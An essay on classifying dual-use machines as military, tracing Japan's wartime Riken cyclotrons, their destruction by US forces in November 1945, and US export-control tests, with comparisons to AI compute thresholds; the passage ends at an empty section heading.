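# Can a dual-use scientific instrument be classified as military by its capability alone? The Riken cyclotrons, the calutron and AI compute

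## What it means to classify a machine as military

Many machines are dual-use, meaning they have both civil and military uses. A government that wants to control weapons has to decide which of these machines to treat as military. The United States made one such decision in November 1945, when its troops in occupied Japan destroyed the country's cyclotrons, research machines that speed up charged particles. Scientists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States had enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, protested at once. In a statement that Time magazine quoted, they declared that men who could not tell "the usefulness of a research machine" from "the military importance of a 16-in. gun" had "no place in positions of authority". The American Secretary of War soon called the decision a mistake.

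A naval gun is easy to classify as military because it can sink ships, its makers built it to do so, and navies own it and fire it in war. Any one of those facts leads to the same answer. With a cyclotron, capability, the builders' purpose and who runs the machine can lead to different answers, so an official has to choose which fact counts. The question is whether capability alone can decide. Governments now face much the same question with the computers that train AI models, which they sort largely by speed and size.

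Part of the trouble in 1945 was a factual error about the machine. *Wanton Act of Barbarism Alleged* (1945), a cable printed in New Zealand's Manawatu Times, describes the wrecked equipment as capable of making atomic bombs, then a few lines later quotes the scientists' reply that a cyclotron is "in no way a bomb producer". The scientists were right, because a cyclotron accelerates particles and does not enrich uranium. The calutron, which did enrich uranium at Oak Ridge, was a different machine, though its builders had reused a cyclotron's magnet and drawn on their own experience with particle beams.

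### Four tests and a lorry

A capability test classifies a machine by what it could do, usually with a number for performance or output. American export law has one for vehicles. The Commerce Control List, which lists goods that may need an export licence, covers an unarmed vehicle derived from a civilian one if it has all four of these features: armour of a stated ballistic standard, simultaneous drive to the front and rear wheels, a gross weight rating above 4,500 kg, and design or modification for off-road use (eCFR). An official could check nearly all of this from the maker's data sheet, without knowing who ordered the vehicle.

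A design test classifies a machine by what its makers built or specially adapted it for. The same entry on the list covers ground vehicles "specially designed" for a military use, and its notes list the signs as bullet-proof tyre casings, armour around the fuel tank or the cab, mountings for weapons, and black-out lighting. Black-out lighting counts as evidence of purpose because civilian hauliers don't fit it, even though it doesn't let a lorry carry more or go further.

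Suppose a lorry with none of these features hauls grain one week and artillery shells the next. A use test classifies a machine by its actual or intended use, so the lorry is civil in the first week and military in the second. A user test classifies a machine by who owns or operates it, so the lorry becomes military on the day an army buys it, even if the army uses it only to deliver bread.

American law combines the tests of end use and end user in one rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*. As of December 2024, exporters needed a licence for certain goods if they knew the goods were meant, even in part, for a military end use in Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua or Venezuela, or for a military end user from one of those countries, wherever located. The listed goods include some hydraulic fluids. A performance figure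 is unlikely to mark hydraulic fluid as a weapon, so the restriction depends on the buyer and the purpose.

The same government rejects the use test for the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of weapons and other defence articles. According to a note in the department's regulations, reproduced in Stony Brook University's *Where are complete versions of the ITAR and USML available?*, the intended use of an article after export, "by itself, is not a factor" in whether the controls apply, so a howitzer bound for a museum is still controlled.

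Both kinds of rule are useful for a practical reason that the regulations do not spell out. A customs officer can check a machine's capability and design at the border, and these stay the same until somebody rebuilds the machine. Its use and user can change overnight without any change to the machine itself, so an official who judges by them at the moment of export is relying on a forecast or somebody's promise.

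Real rules also mix the tests. The off-road condition in the vehicle entry is partly about design. A 2024 copy of the same list, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Category 0—Nuclear Materials, Facilities, and Equipment*, mixes them further in its entry on shipping containers and the detachable bodies of lorries. Under that entry, an ordinary item counts as "modified" if a change gives it military capabilities equivalent to those of an item specially designed for military use. An official therefore has to check both the change and the resulting capabilities.

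### Two ways for a rule to be wrong

A rule is over-inclusive if it catches harmless machines and under-inclusive if it misses dangerous ones. Most rules are both. A capability test applies to machines above a numerical threshold, and raising that threshold to exclude more harmless machines can also exclude more dangerous ones.

Suppose that 10 out of 100 lorries for sale will end up hauling ammunition. A rule that covers every lorry above 10 tonnes catches 6 of those 10, along with 15 of the other 90. If officials lower the limit to 5 tonnes, they catch 9 of the 10 and 50 of the other 90. The lower limit therefore catches three more lorries that will haul ammunition, but also 35 more harmless ones.

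This trade-off does not depend on the figures. Lowering a threshold can add machines to the class but never remove any, so it cannot increase the number of dangerous machines missed or reduce the number of harmless machines caught. Officials can avoid the trade-off only if they find a measure on which every dangerous machine scores higher than every harmless one. Weight is not such a measure for lorries. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert working group wrote for the state's governor, says that most AI risks vary continuously while thresholds are sharp, and that a threshold has to be based on something measurable even where the risk itself is not.

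Rule-makers can add conditions instead of changing the threshold. The vehicle entry requires four features together, which excludes many harmless lorries. It also excludes a heavy, armoured, off-road lorry with only rear-wheel drive, unless another paragraph covers it. Rule-makers can also make exceptions. The entry exempts civilian vehicles specially designed to carry money or valuables, presumably because armoured cash vans kept meeting its conditions. This exemption adds a small design test to a capability test that was too broad.

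Switching to a different test does not eliminate the two errors either. *The California Report* advises against sorting AI developers by headcount and similar company properties, which is in effect a user test. Such a rule could miss a small firm with a hugely influential model (the report's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek) and also include giant companies from other industries that are only trying AI out.

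A fixed limit also becomes outdated faster for AI computation than for lorries. A lorry weight limit means roughly the same thing ten years later, but AI developers use more computation every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that any fixed limit on training computation will catch more models each year, at an accelerating rate. A threshold that covers only a few exceptional systems when legislators write it can later cover ordinary ones too.

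### What follows from the label

Classifying a machine as military does not settle what should happen to it. A government may destroy the machine, as happened to the Riken cyclotrons in 1945. It may forbid people to build, sell or export it, or require a licence first. Or it may only examine it more closely, through reports, inspections or tests.

The consequences of classifying a machine as military can change while the machine stays the same, as US export rules for army lorries show. A final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security placed military vehicles that the President judged no longer warranted a place on the Munitions List under Commerce Department controls. The proposal had covered most unarmoured and unarmed military lorries. Officials had decided that the lorries did not need the strictest controls, without claiming that they had stopped being military.

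How good a test has to be depends on which of these consequences it triggers. Let $p$ be the probability that a machine caught by the rule is dangerous, $H$ the harm that the measure prevents if it is, and $L$ the loss that the measure causes if the machine is harmless. The measure is worth taking when $pH > (1-p)L$, or $p > L/(L+H)$. If the loss is as great as the harm, the probability must exceed one half, but if the loss is one ninety-ninth of the harm, a probability just above one in a hundred is enough.

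Destroying a machine requires the most reliable classification, because the owner of a harmless one loses all of it, along with the research it would have served, and no appeal can restore it. Wrongly refusing a licence loses a sale or causes a delay, and the official can reverse the refusal. Wrongly demanding a report creates some paperwork. $H$ also shrinks with these milder measures, since an inspection prevents nothing unless somebody acts on what it finds, but $L$ usually shrinks much faster. A crude capability test may therefore be good enough to decide whom to inspect but far from good enough to decide what to destroy.

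Much of the writing on AI thresholds treats them as a screening tool. *The California Report* concludes that training compute thresholds, if governments use them at all, may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter for developers who may warrant closer scrutiny. *Beyond Training* (2026) likewise considers them a useful pre-screen, but not a system for governing models once they exist. Neither conclusion supports using the same number for a ban. A threshold that officials chose for screening could easily be reused for a harsher measure, but anyone doing so would need to justify that use separately.

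### The machines

A cyclotron is a flat, round vacuum chamber between the poles of a large magnet. Charged particles such as protons start near the centre. The magnetic field bends their path into a circle, and an electric field pushes them each time they cross a gap. Each push speeds them up and widens their path, so they spiral outward until they reach the edge and strike a target. Physicists study what the collisions produce. The collisions also turn some atoms in the target into radioisotopes (radioactive forms of an element), which doctors and biologists use.

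Isotopes are forms of the same element whose atoms differ in mass because their nuclei hold different numbers of neutrons. Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238, with about 0.7 per cent of the lighter uranium-235. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, which the makers of the Hiroshima bomb needed. The two isotopes behave almost identically in ordinary chemical reactions, so the wartime methods relied on their slight difference in mass.

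A calutron separates uranium isotopes with a magnet. *The Calutron*, Berkeley Lab's history of the machine, explains that electrically charged uranium atoms fly through a magnetic field, where the lighter isotope follows a slightly tighter curve than the heavier one, and collectors at the end of a half-circle catch the separate streams. The atoms' speed is incidental, because the operator wants the sorted material. A cyclotron is used to produce fast particles, so it sends them round many times instead of through a single half-turn.

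Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist who invented the cyclotron, also developed the calutron. Most physicists in 1941 doubted that a calutron would work, because they expected atoms with the same charge to repel one another and spread the beam. Lawrence had seen beams in cyclotrons hold together and guessed that this one would too. His laboratory modified its 37-inch cyclotron for the first demonstration, then built prototypes in the field of a 184-inch magnet that had been nearly complete at the time.

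In this history, "capability" can mean either what a machine does now or what skilled people could make of it. A cyclotron was not an enrichment machine as it stood, but it could be the start of one if it was taken apart and fitted with new equipment between the poles of its magnet, with Lawrence's staff to do the work and an industrial programme to follow. Under the second meaning, many other things were also war equipment, including the silver that the wartime project borrowed from a government vault to make magnet coils. A capability test has to specify which meaning it uses and, if it uses the second, how much conversion work it allows.

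An AI chip is a processor that does many multiplications and additions in parallel, which make up most of the computation in training and running an AI model. Training is the long calculation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. An operation is one arithmetic step. A training cluster is a large set of AI chips connected by fast networks so that they can train one model together.

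Operations per second measure a machine's speed, while total operations measure the size of a training run. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips that each perform $10^{15}$ operations per second. At full speed, which real clusters do not sustain, the cluster performs $10^{19}$ operations per second and needs $10^{7}$ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach $10^{26}$ operations, a threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A cluster of 1,000 such chips would reach the same total in a little over three years. A limit on speed therefore applies to a machine, while a limit on total operations applies to a single calculation, whichever machine runs it.

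## What the Riken cyclotrons were used for, 1937 to 1945

Riken, the Institute of Physical and Chemical Research in Tokyo, began in 1917 as a private institute. Its founders hoped to raise five million yen from industry, while the government promised two million and the imperial family one million. Less than half of the total came in (Low 2006, *Accelerators and politics in postwar Japan*). Riken later formed a commercial arm to support itself, which had links to about 63 companies by 1940. Yoshio Nishina, who had worked with Niels Bohr in Copenhagen, set up a laboratory at Riken in 1931 and built the two cyclotrons that American troops dumped in Tokyo Bay in 1945.

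### The two machines

Nishina wanted a strong source of neutrons, which can turn ordinary atoms into radioactive ones. Ryohei Nakane, who joined the laboratory in 1943, describes what followed in a lecture printed in *第1回 仁科記念シンポジウム「アイソトープ科学の最前線」* (a symposium on isotope science; Nakane, Yano and Yonekura, 2015). A radio company gave Nishina two 23-ton magnets from obsolete transmitters, and his staff turned one into a cyclotron with poles 26 inches across. Ernest Lawrence had used the same kind of magnet at Berkeley, and Nishina sent assistants there to learn from him. Hirao reports in *The History of Cyclotrons in Japan* that the machine produced its first beam in April 1937 and that several private companies supported the laboratory. Craddock, in *Cyclotrons and FFAGs*, calls the machine the first cyclotron to run outside the United States.

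Nishina started on a second machine the same year, with poles 60 inches across and a magnet of about 200 tons. Lawrence, who was building one of the same size, ordered the two magnets together, hoping to lower the price of both. Hirao puts the cost of the Riken machine at 300,000 yen, or about $7 million in 1986 dollars. It first ran in 1939 and produced protons of 9 million electronvolts, briefly a world record. But it produced so few protons that Nishina would not let his eager colleagues use it until he had improved it.

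In 1940 Nishina sent Tameichi Yazaki and two others to Berkeley for advice. Just after they left, Lawrence cabled that the president of the University of California had forbidden him to show them his cyclotron. According to Nakane, the US government had asked Lawrence to use the machine to find out whether the element now called plutonium would split as uranium-235 does, and the president did not want Japanese visitors near an instrument with that role. Lawrence welcomed them anyway and left a colleague to explain the details. Hirao adds that Lawrence let them have the blueprints. In September 1940 the president was already treating the cyclotron as strategic equipment because of what physicists could find out with it, although Lawrence, its inventor, still treated it as ordinary science.

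Yazaki returned and reported that the Riken machine needed rebuilding, and Nishina replaced everything except the magnet. Metal was scarce and the work went slowly. The new drawings date from March 1942, and the staff finished assembly on 10 February 1943. According to the staff's logbooks, which came to light in 2008, the beam lit up a screen on 8 December 1943, and they brought it out of the machine on 15 February 1944. By Craddock's figures, the proton beam soon became about 45 times stronger.

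### Geraniums, mice and uranium

Most of the research that made the laboratory well known used the small cyclotron. Nishina's group used it to make radioactive sodium, fed the sodium to geraniums and mice, and tracked the radiation to see where the sodium went. They did the same with radioactive phosphorus in water plants. During the war they made radioactive carbon and nitrogen to study photosynthesis and how plants take up nitrogen. They also exposed mice, buckwheat and fruit flies to neutrons and compared the genetic damage in the flies with damage from X-rays.

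In nuclear physics, Nishina and the chemist Kenjiro Kimura experimented with fast neutrons. Other laboratories slowed their neutrons down because slow neutrons react far more readily with most atoms. Nishina and Kimura used fast neutrons to make thorium-231 from ordinary thorium in 1938, and in 1940 they reported a new isotope, uranium-237. They also found that fast neutrons could split uranium into two pieces of roughly equal size, while slow neutrons had produced one heavy piece and one light one. Yazaki described this result at Berkeley, and within days Emilio Segrè had repeated the experiment on Lawrence's 60-inch machine and found the same products.

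Fission by fast neutrons also drives an atomic bomb. The group published its results in *Nature* and *Physical Review* before the army had commissioned anything from Riken, so the work was civil by any test based on purpose. It was also closer to the physics of a weapon than what Riken's bomb project later studied.

### The army's uranium project

That project grew out of a chance meeting on a commuter train in 1940, according to *日本における戦時核開発と原爆投下の衝撃*, a chapter by the historian Masakatsu Yamazaki on Japan's wartime nuclear work. Nishina ran into Lieutenant General Takeo Yasuda, head of the army's aviation research institute, who wrote after the war that Nishina had offered to begin experiments towards an atomic bomb. In April 1941 Yasuda asked Riken's director for research on making one. RIKEN's own history says the same and adds that Nishina's laboratory received the job of enriching uranium.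 *Wartime Nuclear Weapons Research in Germany and Japan* (Grunden, Walker and Yamazaki, 2005) likewise treats the work as a military project to develop nuclear weapons, and compares it with the German one, which also failed.

Little happened for nearly two years. By early 1943 Nishina had put Masa Takeuchi, until then a cosmic-ray physicist, in charge of enrichment. The young chemist Kunihiko Kigoshi prepared the uranium, and Hidehiko Tamaki did the theory. That spring they told the army to expect an explosion equal to about 18,000 tons of conventional explosive. Yamazaki and others have since found that Tamaki's calculation was mistaken because it assumed a chain reaction with slow neutrons, as in a reactor. Such a reaction would burst its container and stop long before releasing so much energy. But the forecast impressed the army, which commissioned the research in September 1943, gave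 it priority for materials and named it Ni-Go, after the first syllable of Nishina's name.

Before the war, journals had described thermal diffusion, centrifuges and electromagnetic separation as ways to separate isotopes. Riken chose thermal diffusion, which relies on temperature differences within a gas. Cyclotron laboratories had an advantage in electromagnetic separation, as Lawrence's staff were showing at the time, but Nishina kept his 200-ton magnet for the cyclotron.

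Takeuchi's group made six runs between July 1944 and early 1945, and tests found no enrichment. On the night of 13 April 1945 an air raid burned the apparatus and its building. Nishina had the surviving samples retested on 10 May, and the uranium was unchanged from before the separation. Five days later he decided to stop. The army agreed and, according to one of its reports, was reassured by the thought that the enemy would not succeed for some time either.

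A recent measurement is consistent with this account. Yamagata University keeps a uranium sample that probably comes from Kigoshi's work in 1945. *Scientific Analysis of the RIU2 Sample Associated with Uranium Enrichment Experiment* (2026) reports that 0.72 per cent of the sample's uranium is uranium-235, the natural level. This result alone can't confirm the account, because a sample that never went through the apparatus would have the same composition.

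### What the cyclotrons did for Ni-Go

The weapons project needed a Riken cyclotron to test whether its enrichment was working. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than uranium-238, so an enriched sample should show more fission in the same beam. The group presumably relied on this difference. Yamazaki writes that the group used the small cyclotron and that Fumio Yamazaki, a physicist in the laboratory, took on the measurements at the beginning of 1945. Hirao lists measurements of uranium enrichment among the wartime tasks of the large one. Nakane recalled that the April raid had burned the small cyclotron, in which case the retest in May may have used the large one. The raid cannot have destroyed the small one completely, though, because the Americans still found two cyclotrons at Riken to destroy in November.

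Nakane's lecture includes an outline of Ni-Go. Its third item is building the large cyclotron to collect basic data on fission. *Japanese Atomic Bomb Project* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) lists five research themes for Ni-Go, and two of them, measuring physical constants and analyzing isotopes, are natural work for a cyclotron. On 14 September 1943 Nishina spoke to the cyclotron staff about the machine's purpose. Nakane, reading the logbook 65 years later, guessed that most of them first heard of Ni-Go that day.

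According to Hirao, once the beam worked, the staff measured how readily uranium absorbs neutrons and splits. They also made radioisotopes for luminous paint and research on metals. Nakane remembered few results before the 1945 raids stopped the work. The cyclotrons' contribution to Ni-Go was therefore the uranium measurements.

### Did Nishina want the bomb or the cyclotron?

Nishina died in 1951, during the occupation, without clearly explaining why he took on the project. One reading is that he meant to help it succeed. Yasuda remembered him as rather eager on the train. On 8 December 1942, the first anniversary of the attack on Pearl Harbor, Nishina read the emperor's war rescript to his staff and told them that they too had to do work useful to the country. He asked the army for two tons of uranium, and he had the samples tested again after the apparatus burned.

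The other reading is that Nishina used the army to protect his laboratory and finish his cyclotron. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Yoshio Nishina* reports that some historians think he exploited the military's interest in weapons to get money for the cyclotrons. Just after Pearl Harbor, colleagues heard him say that Japanese scientists should continue basic research even in wartime, and he published the same view the next year. He told Kigoshi that uranium work would keep him out of the fighting and that there was no need to rush it. In another recollection, Nakane (2024) wrote that many researchers joined Ni-Go only on paper, avoided the call-up and continued working on theory or building the cyclotron. Kamata, who came to the laboratory as a schoolboy, writes in *NISHINA TO SONOJIDAI* that he later heard his headmaster and Nishina had quietly arranged such placements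 to keep students from dying at the front.

The dates count against the strongest version of this second reading. Riken had the big magnet in place in 1938, three years before the army asked for anything, and the staff finished assembling the rebuilt machine in February 1943, before the army's commission of that year. Army money may have helped with the rebuilding and the final adjustments, but Riken began building the machine without it. By then, exemption from the call-up may have mattered more to Nishina than money.

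Yamazaki writes that historians still disagree about how far Nishina used the project as a shield. He thinks Nishina was torn between basic research and research useful to the war, and never worried about keeping his distance from the army. This view seems to fit best, because the attempt at enrichment was real, but Nishina had wanted the cyclotron since 1937 and would have kept building it under almost any justification. The same contract covered both, and an outsider could not have told from reading it which work was for the war and which was basic research.

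### The navy and the Kyoto cyclotron

In 1942 the navy commissioned its own uranium project under Bunsaku Arakatsu at Kyoto Imperial University, with initial funding of less than $80,000, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. When Arakatsu's assistant professor warned that nothing would be ready in time for the current war, a naval officer reportedly replied that having results for the next war would be enough.

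Arakatsu had been building a cyclotron since about 1940, with a 39-inch magnet weighing 80 tons. Hirao says that Arakatsu's group had barely finished the magnet by the end of 1944 and never installed its coil. *The Arakatsu and Kimura Laboratories*, a later account from the university, describes the cyclotron as nearly complete in November 1945, which is hard to reconcile with a missing coil. Either way, it had produced no beam when the war ended. Shimizu, a member of the group, recalled in *Historical Sketch of the Scientific Field Survey in Hiroshima* (1982) that they measured how readily slow neutrons split uranium and designed a centrifuge for enrichment, but that air raids had damaged industry too badly for anyone to build it.

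The navy's contract assigned people to theory, neutron reactions, centrifuges and uranium chemistry. The full list in Masaike's *原子核物理学の黎明*, a lecture on the beginnings of nuclear physics in Japan, does not include the cyclotron. Masaike also records that the navy's 30,000 yen for the work reached Arakatsu on 8 September 1945, more than three weeks after the surrender, and that Arakatsu paid it back in January. Low writes that when American officers came in November 1945 with orders to destroy Arakatsu's cyclotron, he told them it had no military use. He had a better case than Nishina, because the army's project specifically named Nishina's large cyclotron.

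### The four tests in mid-1945

If an official had tried to classify the Riken cyclotrons by capability in the summer of 1945, the result would have depended on which capability the rule counted. Neither machine could enrich uranium, so a rule about enrichment would have covered neither. A rule about beam energy would have covered the large one, which would not have been absurd, since Segrè and Glenn Seaborg had used Berkeley's 60-inch cyclotron to identify plutonium-239 in 1941. A rule that counted possible conversions could have covered even the small one, because its magnet was of the same type as the one in Berkeley's first calutron. But a conversion would also have needed uranium, and Yamazaki estimates that all Japanese territory held about a ton at most, when the British and Americans had some 2,000 tons.

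A test based on design gives the clearest answer, that the cyclotrons were civil. Nishina had begun both machines by 1937, and fission was not discovered until the end of 1938, so he cannot have designed either of them for an atomic bomb. The rebuilding of the large one doesn't change this much, because it was modelled on a research cyclotron at Berkeley. Dong-Won Kim's *Yoshio Nishina and two cyclotrons* describes the machines, especially the larger, as successful reverse engineering. The official could still have objected that Ni-Go's plan listed the large cyclotron's construction among its aims.

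The result of the user test depends on how broadly "military" is defined. Riken was a private institute, but it did contract research for the armed forces. In the spring of 1944 the army posted about ten junior technical officers, including Nakane, to Nishina's laboratory, and then a lieutenant colonel to take charge. Even then, a rule that applied only to the armed forces might not have covered Riken, but extending it to military contractors would have covered the whole laboratory, including its studies of photosynthesis.

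The machines would not have been clearly civil under a use test either. The group used the small cyclotron for biology and physics for years, and then to check uranium for the army. If main use decides, it was a research machine, and Masaike notes that the American survey of 10 September 1945 listed the Riken cyclotron as mainly medical. If any military use is enough, as in the American export rule on military end uses, it was military. If only current use counts, there was little use left to classify by July, because Ni-Go had ended and research on the large machine had stopped.

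The official would also have struggled to find out how the cyclotrons had been used. Riken's staff burned their wartime research notes at the surrender, according to Masaike. One army officer's 23-page record of interviews with Nishina survived because a research assistant, Kazuo Kuroda, kept it despite orders to destroy it. Kuroda later emigrated to the United States, and *Atomic Plans Return to Japan* (Guinnessy, 2002) reports that his widow returned the record to Riken 57 years after the war. In the autumn of 1945 an investigator had to rely largely on what the scientists chose to tell him, and Nishina told the soldiers dismantling the large cyclotron that it had "nothing to do with bombs".

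## How the Japanese cyclotrons came to be destroyed in November 1945

General Douglas MacArthur landed in Japan on 30 August 1945 as Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers, or SCAP, a name also used for his headquarters. Two teams of American investigators came to find out what Japanese scientists had done in the war. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project that built the American atomic bombs, had formed one team of about 45 people to study atomic research and the bombed cities. Karl Compton, a physicist and the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, jointly led the other, which also looked into radar and other military work.

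*Burgeoning of Special U.S.-Japan Relations with Nuclear Energy* (Tanaka, 2013) uses American archives to reconstruct the orders that followed. On 17 October SCAP gave Nishina permission to run a cyclotron, and less than six weeks later American soldiers took his cyclotrons apart. Between those dates the Americans had changed the rule by which they judged the machines, though the machines themselves were the same.

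### Rules about purpose

On 20 September Compton advised letting the Japanese do basic nuclear physics if they accepted inspection at any time and did not separate radioactive materials in quantity. He had seen no sign that they had tried to make an atomic bomb. Ten days later Robert Furman, who led the inquiry into atomic research for Groves's team, reported that Japan's government and armed forces had had no definite plan to develop one. Both men underrated Ni-Go. Compton's advice still made sense, because it relied more on inspection and a ban on enrichment than on the scientists' good record.

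Two days after Compton's advice, SCAP sent the Japanese government *Directive No. 3* (1945), an order mostly about wages, rationing and factories. It also prohibited research that "has as its object" the mass separation of uranium-235 or of other radioactive elements. Because the ban depended on the purpose of the research, a physicist could still bombard any material with neutrons as long as he wasn't working towards large-scale separation. Laboratories had to let Allied inspectors in at all times and report on their projects every month.

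MacArthur's staff used other tests in the same document. They banned the production of parts "especially designed" for weapons, which is a design test. They also banned the production of every type of aircraft, "including those designed for civilian use". They were evidently able to outlaw a whole class of machine regardless of its purpose, but they did not do this for cyclotrons.

Separate instructions of 25 September covered existing equipment. According to Low, SCAP told its forces to destroy or scrap arms, warships, aircraft and military installations, but to spare equipment suitable for peacetime civilian use. They could also keep anything new or unique that was worth studying. The civilian exemption reverses the usual capability test, because it depends on whether a machine could do civilian work, whatever it did in the war. Every dual-use machine qualifies by definition, but it would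 also count as military under a rule that covered anything an army could use, so an official applying both rules has to know which takes precedence. Under the September instructions the exemption did, and it should have protected the cyclotrons.

Groves's team thought more about people. According to an account from Kyoto University's Yukawa Institute, the team ended its report by drawing attention to the directive's controls on nuclear physics and listing four groups they should apply to. The groups were at Riken and the universities of Tokyo, Kyoto and Osaka, and the team named Nishina and four other physicists as their leaders. This was a mild user test, because the people listed faced supervision rather than the loss of their equipment.

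On 15 October, Nishina asked MacArthur for permission to operate a cyclotron for studies in biology, medicine, chemistry and metallurgy. SCAP agreed two days later, provided that he kept to Directive No. 3. Before the end of the month it narrowed the permit with an amendment that, according to the National Diet Library's catalogue, let Nishina investigate radioactive substances and neutrons "only in the fields of biology and medicine". The record gives no reason, but SCAP's staff presumably dropped chemistry and metallurgy because anyone working on uranium for a bomb needs both. At this point they were still basing their decisions on how the cyclotron would be used, and were distinguishing between uses more finely than before.

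### A wider order

On 31 October the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, ordered the occupation forces to seize all facilities connected with atomic energy research and detain the people who had worked on it. The order, numbered WX79907, also prohibited any research on atomic energy "and related matters".

Directive No. 3 required officials to consider the purpose of research, whereas the new order required them to consider its subject, which could include almost anything in nuclear physics. Feeding radioactive sodium to a geranium does not help enrich uranium, but the experiment might well count as a "related matter" because the sodium is made by a nuclear reaction in a cyclotron. The Joint Chiefs set no threshold and named no particular capability, but in practice their order covered any machine that could be used for research on atomic nuclei, so it amounted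 to a very loose capability test.

SCAP's staff could not tell whether Nishina's permit was still valid after the order, so they asked the War Department in Washington whether he could continue using one cyclotron. On 10 November, the department replied that all atomic research was prohibited and ordered SCAP to destroy four cyclotrons, located at Riken, Osaka Imperial University and Kyoto Imperial University.

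Low writes that Nishina's request prompted the destruction. By following the rules, Nishina brought his cyclotron to Washington's attention. Low adds that this was the only research programme the Japanese had to abandon because SCAP objected. Other scientists avoided work that the Americans might consider a violation.

### Four days in November

On 20 November investigators from Allied headquarters visited Nishina's laboratory. The same day Thomas Smith, an American naval officer who spoke Japanese, came to Kyoto with two officers from the Navy Department. Bunsaku Arakatsu proudly showed them his unfinished cyclotron, and Smith then told him they had orders to destroy it.

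Masaike quotes the diary entries for the next two days by Sakae Shimizu, one of Arakatsu's physicists. On 21 November American soldiers drove to the house of an acquaintance of Arakatsu's, south of the city, and took 16 packages of uranium metal that the navy had supplied for research during the war. The next morning about twenty soldiers with loaded weapons entered the laboratory, forced out the two men working there and took the notebooks. Shimizu wrote that work in the laboratory had continued until the last moment.

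By then the Americans had the uranium, the papers and the building. Arakatsu's group could not have done any weapons work with an incomplete cyclotron while soldiers occupied the room. Destroying the magnet could only guard against weapons work after the soldiers left, and regular inspections could have largely done that too.

Army engineers started dismantling the cyclotrons in Tokyo, Osaka and Kyoto simultaneously on the morning of 24 November. An article in the Tokyo newspaper Jiji Shimbun, translated in SCAP's *Press translations, Social Series 0180* (1946), described the scene at Riken. A platoon arrived with two bulldozers, told the staff of its orders and began at once. Nishina and officials of the Central Liaison Office, which handled the Japanese government's dealings with the occupation, had gone to Allied headquarters beforehand to ask for the reason. The officers there told him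 only that they had a directive from higher up.

The newspaper reported that the soldiers finished in a few hours, but clearing the site must have taken longer. An Associated Press photograph in Flashbak's *Japanese atom labs*, captioned "Atom Gun", shows an American engineer battalion still removing parts from a cyclotron in Nishina's laboratory on 4 December.

Four cyclotrons were destroyed. Early reports said five because, Low explains, American army personnel had mistaken another piece of equipment at Osaka for a cyclotron. The soldiers left other particle accelerators standing, including Van de Graaff generators at the universities of Tohoku, Tokyo and Osaka and a Cockcroft-Walton machine at Kyoto. Both types use high voltage to accelerate particles, and physicists use them to study nuclear reactions, though at lower energies than a large cyclotron reaches. A consistent rule about machines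 for nuclear research would have covered them too, but the War Department seems to have condemned only cyclotrons.

### The protests and the admission

American scientists heard the news within a day. The Oak Ridge statement, which the Manawatu Times printed at some length, compared the destruction to the German burning of the library at Louvain and demanded that the responsible officials answer for it. The statement wrongly claimed that Japan had given up its atomic efforts long before the German surrender on 8 May 1945. Nishina decided to stop a week after the surrender. This error did not affect the statement's main argument, which was about what a cyclotron is for.

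Charles Coryell, a chemist, blamed MacArthur personally. Milton Burton, another chemist, thought the army was either deliberately carrying its wartime security measures into the peace or acting out of ignorance. On 5 December Compton, whose advice the authorities had ignored, wrote to Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, calling the destruction an "act of utter stupidity" that had badly damaged civilian trust in the army. In Japan, Susumu Hotta sent MacArthur a written protest that survives in the American archives. Masaike remarks that Hotta and Smith, the interpreter at Kyoto, both believed that scholarship belongs to all humanity and outlasts wars.

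Australia had a more practical complaint, because it had wanted the machines for itself. On 27 November its Department of External Affairs (1945) reminded its legation in Washington that Canberra had already asked for cyclotrons as reparations. The advance party of an Australian scientific mission had reached Tokyo in mid-November with instructions to look into getting one, about a week before the engineers began work. Acheson replied in *The Secretary of State to the Australian Minister (Eggleston)* that the State Department agreed that all practicable steps should be taken to preserve scientific equipment until the Allies had settled reparations. The order to destroy the cyclotrons had come from another department in Washington.

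Patterson admitted on 15 December that the order had been a mistake. On 11 January, while visiting Japan, he told reporters that he had not known of any directive to destroy the cyclotrons and that he would take responsibility for it. On 20 January the State Department formally expressed regret to Australia. It explained that SCAP had acted on a specific order that the War Department had issued without "the thorough consideration which the subject deserved".

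Nishina published his account in English as "A Japanese Scientist Describes Destruction of Cyclotrons" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (June 1947). He had already spoken to Jiji Shimbun from his sickbed in January 1946, saying that losing his own child would have been a lighter blow and that the destruction came just as his group expected to complete the most important part of its work. When he had pressed the Americans for an explanation, they had told him that they fully considered the opinions of various scientists before deciding. The State Department's note, written within days of that interview, makes that claim very hard to believe.

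### The order that replaced it

On the day of Patterson's admission, the Joint Chiefs sent SCAP a new order, WX88780. It released the scientists from detention and let them return to their laboratories, but kept the ban on atomic energy research. To enforce the ban, SCAP was to check regularly on the scientists and on every facility where atomic energy could be studied, and to seize uranium and thorium, the raw materials for nuclear fuel.

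The new order still contained a capability test, since it covered facilities where such research could take place, and this test was hardly narrower than the one in the October order. But a facility that met it now faced an inspection, so a mistake about a harmless laboratory would take up an afternoon of its staff's time. The seizures shifted from machines to materials. A cyclotron has many uses besides uranium research and can contribute little to a bomb without uranium or thorium, so controlling these materials blocked the dangerous work and left nearly all the rest possible.

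The order was also flawed because the Joint Chiefs told SCAP to keep it from the Japanese until further notice. They had never let SCAP publish the October order either. As far as Japanese physicists could know, Directive No. 3 was still the law, and it prohibited only mass separation. SCAP could not openly explain that it now wanted no nuclear physics at all, so it had to hope that the scientists would hold back voluntarily. In a March 1946 memo filed with SCAP's *SCAPIN-984* (1946), an officer at headquarters conceded that there had been "no clear cut policy concerning research".

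Changing from destruction to inspection also meant that SCAP had to find and pay people who knew what to look for. Three physicists joined SCAP in January 1946. Gerald Fox and Harry Kelly had worked on radar during the war, and Low notes that they had no nuclear secrets to let slip because neither had been in the Manhattan Project. The third, Russell Fisher, was a nuclear physicist from Northwestern University. In February, two months after the order, Fisher reported that SCAP had still not put the controls in WX88780 into effect, and he asked for a special unit to run them.

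### Who made the mistake

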